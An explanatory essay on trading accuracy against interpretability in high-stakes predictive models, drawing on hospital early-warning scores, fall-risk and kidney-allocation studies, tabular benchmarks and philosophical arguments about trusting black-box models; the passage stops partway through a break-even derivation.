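# Accuracy and interpretability in high-stakes uses of predictive models

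## What is being traded, and what an explanation is for

Predictive models use known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will get worse, whether a chemical is toxic, or whether a borrower will repay. In high-stakes uses, where someone can lose their health or livelihood because of a wrong estimate, people generally want a model to be right as often as possible and want to understand how it reaches its estimates. But sometimes nobody can understand how the most accurate model does this.

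A hospital that wants early warning of which ward patients are about to deteriorate can install software that combines thousands of decision trees, each one a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. Or it can keep a one-page table on which a nurse adds up points for breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other readings. The software was somewhat more accurate on past patients, but no doctor or nurse can work out how it arrived at a given prediction.

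Hospitals face this choice. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six warning scores on 362,926 stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System, and a machine-learning model called eCART performed best. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* describes an earlier eCART that combined thousands of trees. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built the current version from 97 inputs, adding trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by those before it. (The 2024 and 2025 papers both have authors affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART.) The main alternative in the Yale comparison was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can work out without a computer.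 Two other AI scores in the comparison, both proprietary, did no better than NEWS, so accepting an unreadable model does not guarantee a hospital better accuracy.

eCART is a black-box model: people cannot follow its route from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term on either of two grounds. The model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret, in which case it need not be complicated at all. NEWS is an interpretable model, simple enough in form for a person to trace how it reaches each output. Size matters here as much as type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict test: could a person take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time? A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can fail that test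 more badly than a small neural network.

People give up a readable decision tree for a random forest because forests usually predict better. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared the two on ten data sets. On a letter-recognition task, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases and the forest 3.4%, but on a diabetes data set the gap was only about one percentage point. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

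A hospital that picks the black box can still ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind, feature attribution, assigns each input a contribution to the output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average patient's is 10%. The method divides the difference into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Because a separate method produces these explanations, they can differ from what the model computes. Faithfulness is how closely they match it.

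### Performance, counted on 1,000 patients

How much better eCART is than NEWS depends on what one counts. The table below rescales the results of Edelson and colleagues to 1,000 hospital stays, of which 46 ended in deterioration (death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care). Each score raises an alert at the threshold the researchers chose for moderate risk, which is 5 points on NEWS and 94 out of 100 on eCART.

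| Per 1,000 hospital stays | NEWS | eCART |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, after an alert | 39 | 39 |
| Deteriorated, no alert | 7 | 7 |
| Did not deteriorate, but had an alert | 279 | 165 |
| Did not deteriorate, no alert | 675 | 789 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 84% |
| Specificity | 71% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.829 | 0.895 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 39 of 46. Specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. At these thresholds, the black box catches no more deteriorating patients than the paper table does, and it warns later, a median of 22 hours ahead compared with 31 for NEWS. But it produces 114 fewer false alarms per 1,000 stays. This is a substantial benefit because staff tend to ignore a system that often raises false alarms, and each one can pull nurses away from someone sicker.

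Lowering the threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. eCART ranks about nine in ten such pairs correctly, and NEWS a little over eight in ten. But Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a high AUC cannot by itself show that a model is worth using, because it leaves out how much harm each kind of error does. Choosing a threshold means weighing those harms against each other. For a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient who has cancer.

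AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of deterioration should deteriorate. Churpek and colleagues found that eCART was well calibrated at low scores, but that at high scores more patients deteriorated than the model predicted.

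All of these numbers come from past patients and can change under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and those it meets in use. eCART's developers trained it on data from seven hospitals in Illinois, then externally validated it by running it on records from 21 hospitals in other states. Its AUC was 0.861 and 0.872 in two of the health systems and 0.807 in the third. These are lower than the Yale figure partly because this study counted every score during a stay, while the Yale study sampled one score per stay. The third system's records had more gaps in breathing-rate trends, and the highest breathing rate of the past day is eCART's most important input. NEWS, which also uses breathing rate, performed worst there too, so the drop could be due to the gaps in the records or to patients whose outcomes were harder to predict.

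### Three purposes of explanation

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares a hypothetical diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and gives no reasons with a physician who errs 15% of the time and can explain every decision. The paper supposes that most people would hesitate to trust the tool, though this is a thought experiment and not a survey. Whether the hesitation makes sense depends on what anyone would have done with an explanation.

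One use of explanations is as evidence of where a model is reliable. Developers and regulators want this evidence about the model as a whole. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats the developer's use as a decision problem. The developer sees the test cases, the model's predictions and the explanations, then chooses a revised model, and the payoff is the revised model's accuracy on those cases. By this measure, an explanation that doesn't lead to a better model has no value. Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the standard evidence for reliability is a track record on test data, which experts can compile without looking inside the model. This is a strong alternative to explanations, but the record carries over only if future cases resemble the tested ones.

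A second use of an explanation is to help the person who must decide what to do with a model's output. That person usually knows things the model does not take into account. US judges use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that factor themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They could see the omission in a readable model, but they could not learn of it from COMPAS's accuracy in tests.

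The person affected by a decision is also owed reasons, and Huang and Grote distinguish two things that person may want. Recourse is guidance on how to get a different decision next time. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the institution revoke its decision. Developers and institutions have the burden of proving that a model is reliable, but the burden moves to the person who contests a decision, who has to find the error in it, usually without technical training.

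A model can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. eCART has a strong track record, including 205,946 admissions that it scored in real time, but Churpek and colleagues list its difficulty of interpretation as a limitation and note that clinicians need to know what is driving an individual patient's risk. A nurse who sees a score of 95 cannot tell from it whether to worry about the lungs or the blood pressure. With the Modified Early Warning Score, another hand-scored table in the Yale comparison, a nurse can trace every point, but its AUC of 0.757 was the lowest of the six, and it produced roughly 325 false alarms per 1,000 stays at its moderate threshold.

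In lending, an explanation can be useful to the applicant without showing whether the model is reliable. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan had her income been $5,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. It gives her a target to aim for. But if the bank's file also contains a debt that is not hers, the explanation will not reveal the mistake, so it gives her no grounds to contest the decision. Huang and Grote conclude that explanations of this kind are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. An auditor would also learn little from this one about whether the model works. *GFGE* (2026) makes the more general point that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

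### How the dispute began

Breiman's paper criticized his own profession. He guessed that 98% of statisticians assumed an equation for the process behind the data and then drew conclusions from the fitted equation. The rest treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted cases not used to fit it. Biostatistician friends told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum equation, and would choose it over "fifty trees hooked together" even if it was somewhat less accurate. He replied that the goal was accurate information, and that a model that predicts poorly is a poor source of it. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, hardly better than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone would survive. A forest had an error rate of 12.3%, and different variables were important in it. In a comment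 printed with the paper, the statistician D. R. Cox accepted that a black box can be the better choice when future cases closely resemble the data, as in real-time flood forecasting. But he said that much prediction concerns quite different conditions, where it becomes more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac added that his firm sometimes could not use a score until lawyers and regulators had approved it, which required the score to be very readable. He also maintained that the firm's readable scorecards could predict as well as a forest.

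By 2016 interpretability had become a research field, but Lipton found that researchers disagreed about what the word meant. Some wanted grounds for trust, and others wanted clues about causes, performance that carries over to new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, or fairness. He pointed out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. He asked researchers to specify which meaning they intended, and warned against giving up predictive power merely to appease institutions that dislike new methods. Rudin took a much firmer position, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black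 box unnecessary, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) even questions whether a high-stakes decision ever truly requires a black box. Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as hospital records. On her view, the gap between NEWS and eCART may only mean that nobody has yet tried hard enough to build an interpretable score as good as eCART.

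## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

NEWS is a weak test of Rudin's position because nurses must be able to add it up on paper from a few readings. Researchers now use computers to build interpretable models from the same records used for black-box models, and these are a fairer comparison for a model like eCART.

### How the better interpretable models work

The simplest interpretable models are scoring systems like NEWS. Many hospitals use one, the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, to judge which patients are likely to fall. Cut-offs at 6 and 13 points separate low, moderate and high risk. Its designers chose the points for each factor based on published evidence and clinical judgement. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) instead used an optimisation program to find the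 points that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients at the existing cut-offs. No factor could have negative points, and a higher-risk level of age, medication or equipment could not have fewer points than a lower-risk one. Here is an invented patient scored both ways.

| Risk factor | Original points | Refitted points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70–79 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Incontinence | 2 | 2.9 |
| One item of patient care equipment | 1 | 1.8 |
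| Two or more drugs that raise the risk of falling | 5 | 2.4 |
| Needs help to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Total | 12 | 14.6 |

The original tool puts her at moderate risk and the refitted one at high risk, mainly because needing help to move now counts for over three times as much. Sparse scoring systems also limit the number of factors and usually use whole-number points, so that staff can memorise them.

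A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Rudin's example predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Finding the best short list is hard because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of conditions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, found that methods designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train.

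Generalized additive models are more flexible. They have this form:

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y is the outcome and E[y] its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. The function g converts that probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that the contributions can sum to any value. The baseline is b₀, and each fᵢ is a curve for one input, which can bend so that both low and high blood pressure raise the risk. The last sum is optional and covers selected pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

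Suppose a model of this kind for ward patients has a baseline of −3.0. One patient's breathing rate adds 1.4, her blood pressure 0.7, her age 0.3, and the combination of her age and breathing rate 0.2. The total is −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40%. A doctor can check each of these numbers against a graph. Doctors who did this with a model of pneumonia deaths found a dangerous error.

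Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits such a model by boosting, the tree-by-tree technique behind eCART. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The program cycles through the inputs many times, and at each input it adds to the model a very small tree that uses only that input. All the trees for breathing rate, for example, then add up to a single curve. A tree in an ordinary boosted model can split on several inputs, so the sum of its trees can't be separated into one curve per input. The EBM program also detects useful pairs of inputs, and it averages the curves over several models fitted to different subsamples of the data.

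### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin's claim is about tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful measurement such as age or blood pressure. She reports that complex methods and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy once analysts have prepared the data well.

The theory behind this starts from something Breiman had noticed, which is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, built an argument on it. Take some large family of models, and let the loss L(f) measure how badly a model f does on the data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best one's:

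$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

Suppose that every complicated model in the family has a simple one fairly close to it, as a smooth curve always has a staircase close to it. If the Rashomon set is wide enough, it must include one of these simple models. So if the assumption holds, a good simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. It is also usually impossible to measure the set directly. As an easy check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several very different methods on the data. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large.

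Noisy outcomes make the Rashomon set larger. Suppose one model is right about 95% of cases and a simpler one about 90%, and someone flips a random 20% of the recorded outcomes. The first model now agrees with the record in 77% of cases and the second in 74%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so the simpler model is now in the Rashomon set if ε is three points. With 40% flipped, the gap would be one point. Real records are not quite like this, but the effect is similar because whether a patient falls or a borrower defaults depends on a lot that no record contains. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a second mechanism in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Flexible models fit chance patterns in noisy data and then do badly on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform nearly as well as the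 best one.

If this theory is right, interpretable models should lose little accuracy when the task is to predict what happens to people, and more when the inputs nearly determine the answer.

### What the comparisons found

Some results fit Rudin's claim very well. Liyanage and Thayasivam reprint a comparison from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. On census data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.928 and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had 0.927. Both had 0.981 on card fraud, and on heart disease the EBM had 0.898 and XGBoost had 0.851. But the comparison covers only three data sets, and the numbers come from the EBM's own developers.

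In a more demanding test, reported in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who reported a past heart attack. The EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.8430, and even logistic regression reached 0.8405. The best result, 0.8440, came from TabICL, a tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, so that it can take in a new table of cases with known outcomes and predict others without further training. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. These figures leave out two survey items, a heart disease diagnosis and a chest scan, that may be consequences of a heart attack. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, fifty times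 the gap between the EBM and TabICL.

A single data set can favour either side by luck, so benchmarks pool many of them. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that now uses 51 data sets and rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players. On each data set, the method with the smaller error beats the other. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Elo doesn't measure the size of the wins, so the leaderboard also includes "improvability", which is the average, over data sets, of how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's. The results below are from October 2026, as given in *TabAbax* (2026). Every row except the first is for an ensemble of tuned models.

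| Method | Elo, all data sets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

These ratings imply that the EBM beats XGBoost on about 35% of data sets and Kumo-Tabular on about 2%. So on average there is a trade-off, even for tabular data. Against boosted trees it is modest in classification, where the error bars for the EBM and XGBoost overlap, and where the EBM is slightly ahead if both run at their default settings. In regression, where the task is to predict a quantity, the EBM is nearly 300 points behind XGBoost. A better readable method would probably not close that gap, since EBMs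 were already among the two strongest interpretable methods for regression in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. (The other was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.)

An improvability of 20.6% can correspond to a small difference in AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.90 on some data set, and the error is the distance from 1, a method with 20.6% less error would have an AUC of about 0.92. Part of that difference is luck, because picking the best of 99 methods on a given data set partly selects for chance.

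Foundation models have widened the gap since Rudin wrote. By November 2026, a version of the foundation model LimiX-2 led TabArena with 1,998 points, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). *TabTune* (2025) put earlier foundation models 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of boosted trees in accuracy. Foundation models are also harder to interpret than boosted trees, although *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside one. Yet TabICL gained almost nothing on the heart attack survey, possibly because of noise. TabAbax, another foundation model, was trained on data from which its developers had filtered out hard-to-predict tables. They warn that it may do worse on noisy tasks with a weak signal, and they think many real data sets are like this.

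### What additive models leave out

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four kinds of black box with an additive model made of smooth curves, without pair terms. Averaged over their classification data sets, the black boxes had an AUC of 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. The additive model therefore closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An EBM's pair terms might close some of it, but Selbæk and Hammer did not test an EBM.

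Their main subject was post-hoc explanations, which they tested by turning each explanation into a predictor. They added up the effects that the explanation assigns to the inputs and compared the total with the black box's prediction for unseen cases. Predictors made from SHAP, a widely used kind of feature attribution, reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. Predictors made from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, reproduced 54%. When the researchers scrambled the explanations, the scores fell below zero, so the test depends on what an explanation contains.

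The SHAP predictor had an AUC of 0.895 against real outcomes, slightly below that of the additive model that Selbæk and Hammer fitted directly to the data. This weakens the case for choosing a black box and explaining it afterwards, because someone who knows the black box only through such explanations knows about as much as they could have learned from an additive model. The black box still predicts better, but only because of interactions that the explanation omits.

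### Using both kinds of model

An institution can also use readable rules for most cases and a black box for the rest. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this for allocating donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US are never transplanted, and many deteriorate while coordinators offer them to one candidate after another on the waiting list. The researchers wanted to identify kidneys to offer outside the normal order, so they predicted whether any of the first 100 candidates would accept each one.

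They used a decision tree and 80 rules extracted from a random forest, each with a 99% confidence interval for the chance of early acceptance. They counted leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as needlessly taking one out, so a kidney should leave the queue if its chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds. A rule is applied only if its whole interval is above or below two-thirds. For example, the tree gives a 3–7% chance of early acceptance to kidneys in roughly the worst tenth on the standard quality index, with scarring in over 20% of their filtering units and vessel changes of at least 10%, so these kidneys leave the queue. If the tree and the forest rules conflict, or neither gives a clear enough result, the case goes to XGBoost, which stands in for a human expert.

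| Who decides | Kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree is certain | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules are certain | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| XGBoost | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

The rules settled 93.5% of the test kidneys. Overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and the penalty for errors was 9.1% higher. Most of the increase came from kidneys for which only one set of rules gave a certain answer. If those also went to XGBoost, the rules would still settle 79% of cases and the penalty would be only 3.1% higher. Accuracy here means agreement with transplant teams' past decisions, which were not always right. A doctor can trace the decision on any one kidney, but the system's 113 deciding rules are a lot to keep in mind.

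In the fall-risk study the gap was wider. The original tool had an AUC of 0.86, the refitted score 0.91 (with some extra data from hospital records) and XGBoost 0.94. But only 498 of about 54,000 stays involved a fall, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled patients as high or low risk mainly by how many intensive precautions nurses had taken. XGBoost may therefore have scored higher because it was better at predicting what nurses do. A fall in the six months before admission is worth 5 points in the original tool but none in the refitted one. A nurse would notice this and could ask whether the labels caused it.

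### Images, text, molecules and proteins

All of these comparisons used tables in which each column means something on its own. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel, but the evidence of a tumour is in patterns across thousands of pixels, not in the brightness of any one, and the same pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. Similarly, a model of text that weighs words one at a time will treat "not bad" as two negative words.

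People can use a readable model on raw data if they turn the data into a table first. Three of Selbæk and Hammer's data sets began as cells under a microscope, emails and chemical compounds. Before anyone fitted a model, a doctor had graded the cells on nine features, and other people had reduced the emails to 57 numbers (mostly word frequencies) and the compounds to 41 numerical descriptors. This approach works only if somebody already knows which features matter. A neural network extracts its own features from the raw data, and these need not correspond to any concept that people have.

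For molecules, the accuracy gap between interpretable and more complex models depends on what determines the property being predicted. If a known fragment makes compounds toxic, a rule that checks for the fragment is easy to read and may work well. If toxicity depends on three-dimensional shape and on how several fragments combine, there may be no short rule that predicts it well.

Rudin and her collaborators have tried to design interpretable neural networks for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and displays the matches. This design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The network is only partly interpretable, though, because a person can see which patches it matched but can't trace how the ordinary neural network inside it computed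 their similarity.

No interpretable model competes with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, which predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. Amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up touching, so the effect of each one depends on many others, and nobody has found a short set of rules that captures this. Researchers who insisted on an interpretable model would have to determine structures in the laboratory or do without them.

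### The cost of building a good one

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable computing and expert time to build. She thinks high-stakes decisions justify this effort, because the consequences of a flawed model can be far worse. In the fall-risk study, for example, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues describe XGBoost as available off the shelf, whereas their own method needs clinical knowledge at the start to set its constraints.

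Someone also has to read the finished model for its readability to be of much use. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent do this by comparing the 113 kidney rules with published research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for 8. If doctors confirm that such reviews are sound, much of the labour could become inexpensive. For now, a hospital without statisticians may have to choose between a mediocre readable score and an excellent black box, even if an excellent readable score is possible in principle.

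Black boxes also have drawbacks, which mostly appear after training. In the heart attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

### From a gap in AUC to decisions

Hospitals use a cut-off to decide which patients to act on, and the same difference in AUC can have different effects at different cut-offs. The refitted fall score's AUC was 0.05 higher than the original tool's. At a cut-off of 6, both scores flagged 95% of high-risk patients, but the refitted score wrongly flagged 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the original. At a cut-off of 13, the refitted score flagged 34% of high-risk patients, compared with 29% for the original, and the share of low-risk patients wrongly flagged fell only from 4% to 2%.

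For the kidneys, the system of rules is 1.3 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, which amounts to nearly 290 extra errors in 21,574 decisions. In about 215 of these, a hard-to-place kidney stays in the queue. The test data included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone unused. XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, and the system of rules flagged 1,920. Nobody knows how many of the extra 159 would have reached a patient, but a transplant programme might well think readable rules don't justify losing those transplants.

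On the heart attack survey, the EBM gave up no accuracy compared with XGBoost. At a threshold meant to catch 85% of cases, both models correctly cleared 67.9% of people without a past heart attack. The EBM caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same disparity. This is a serious fault that the models' AUCs do not measure.

One should check whether a gap in accuracy between two models could be due to chance before giving it weight. When Liyanage and Thayasivam fitted the EBM to the heart disease data, its AUC averaged 0.887, which is 0.011 lower than the 0.898 reported in the documentation for the same method. Repeated random splits of one data set can give false confidence, because the splits share most of their cases. Selbæk and Hammer therefore count each data set only once in their significance tests.

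Bin Tareaf and colleagues show how to do this for two models on one data set. They decided in advance that a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC would be negligible. They then used DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs on the same people. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does. They checked whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.005 and +0.005. It did for eight of the nine models compared with the EBM, and the ninth, a foundation model restricted to small samples of the data, was worse than the EBM. Finding no significant difference would have been much weaker evidence, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

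McNemar's test is a simpler method for comparing two models at a fixed threshold. It uses only the cases on which the models decide differently, and compares how often each was right. If there are 60 such cases, chance is an adequate explanation for a split of 33 to 27, but not for one of 45 to 15.

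## When performance is reason enough without an explanation

Suppose a hospital has run one of these tests and the black box is clearly more accurate than the best interpretable model. The hospital still has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model nobody can understand. Several philosophers think it often does, and their arguments draw mainly on medicine.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

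In a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on accurate models that can't be explained. He begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes that matter, but London thinks medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of prescribing it.

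His next premise is that when medicine does have an explanation, it is often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers who gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer had to stop their trial early because more people were getting cancer and dying in the treated group than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although there is usually a plausible theory of why they should work.

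London concludes that where causes are only partly understood, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. A less accurate model leaves more patients undiagnosed or sends more of them for needless tests, so anyone who prefers it should be able to name a benefit that outweighs these harms. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without such a benefit, "simply a lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge. One difficulty for London is that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its output, and they may ignore a warning they don't understand.

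London's conclusion applies only to tasks on which someone has tested the model. He wants regulators to restrict each model to such tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He applies this limit to the pneumonia model, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London argues that the model was right about who dies under usual care. The danger was that a hospital might use it for a different task, deciding who needs intensive care. He adds that a readable model can make this mistake more tempting, since people who see an association may take it for a cause.

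### Trust in a reliable process

London's examples show that doctors rely on treatments they can't explain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why this can be justified, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, an oncologist can justifiably believe that a dose is right without knowing how the model calculated it.

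Someone first has to establish that the model is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare outputs with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result is an artefact of one model's assumptions, look at how earlier implementations succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a post-hoc explanation can't replace this evidence. The explanation comes from a second algorithm, and a doctor looking at its heat map can't see how that algorithm works any better than she can see how the first one does. She would need a reason to trust it too. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because it later calls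 transparency necessary for establishing reliability, though not sufficient.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and say they are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between believing and acting.

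Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions the demand for interpretability more directly. People want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness or reliability, and she argues that there may be other ways to achieve them. She also denies that tracing a model's calculations justifies its output. She compares this to answering a question about one's reasons by describing how one's neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper).

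The heart attack survey supports Krishnan on fairness. The EBM was fully readable, yet it missed a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men. Researchers found this by counting errors separately for each sex, which works just as well on a black box. But counting only finds disparities that someone thinks to look for, while a person reading a model's curves may notice a problem nobody suspected. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

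### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A predictive model's performance can vary more between hospitals than a drug's, because human bodies work in much the same way from place to place, while the model relies on records that depend on which tests a hospital orders, what its staff write down and how its software stores the data. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. eCART also did worse in the health system with more gaps in its breathing-rate records. A model's performance could even change within one hospital, since a hospital can change its records software over a weekend.

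London could reply that drugs are less stable than this suggests. He points out that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, so doctors have to guess how age or other illnesses will alter a drug's effect. To deal with instability, he asks developers to test a model on several data sets, find out where it breaks down and keep auditing it after deployment. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the analogy. A good trial of aspirin in one country is strong evidence for doctors in another, whereas a hospital that buys a model needs evidence from its own patients or very similar ones.

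Even then, a trial is evidence of a model's performance only under the trial's conditions, and somebody has to judge whether the next patient falls within them. If dose-AI has been right for thousands of adults, that is little evidence that it will be right for a child. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem insofar as it could undermine this kind of generalisation or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

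Readable models can fail on unfamiliar patients too. NEWS, for example, did worst in the same health system where eCART did worst. But a doctor who can read a model's rules may see in advance that one of them makes no sense for a child. With a black box, she may not discover the problem until the model makes errors. How much this matters depends partly on how often unfamiliar patients turn up.

### A break-even rule

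A little algebra makes this more precise. Let g be the black box's gain in sensitivity over the readable model on the kinds of cases that developers have tested, and let l be its loss on other kinds. Let u be the share of true cases that belong to untested kinds. The black box finds more cases overall if its gains outweigh its losses:

$$(1-u)\,g > u\,l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

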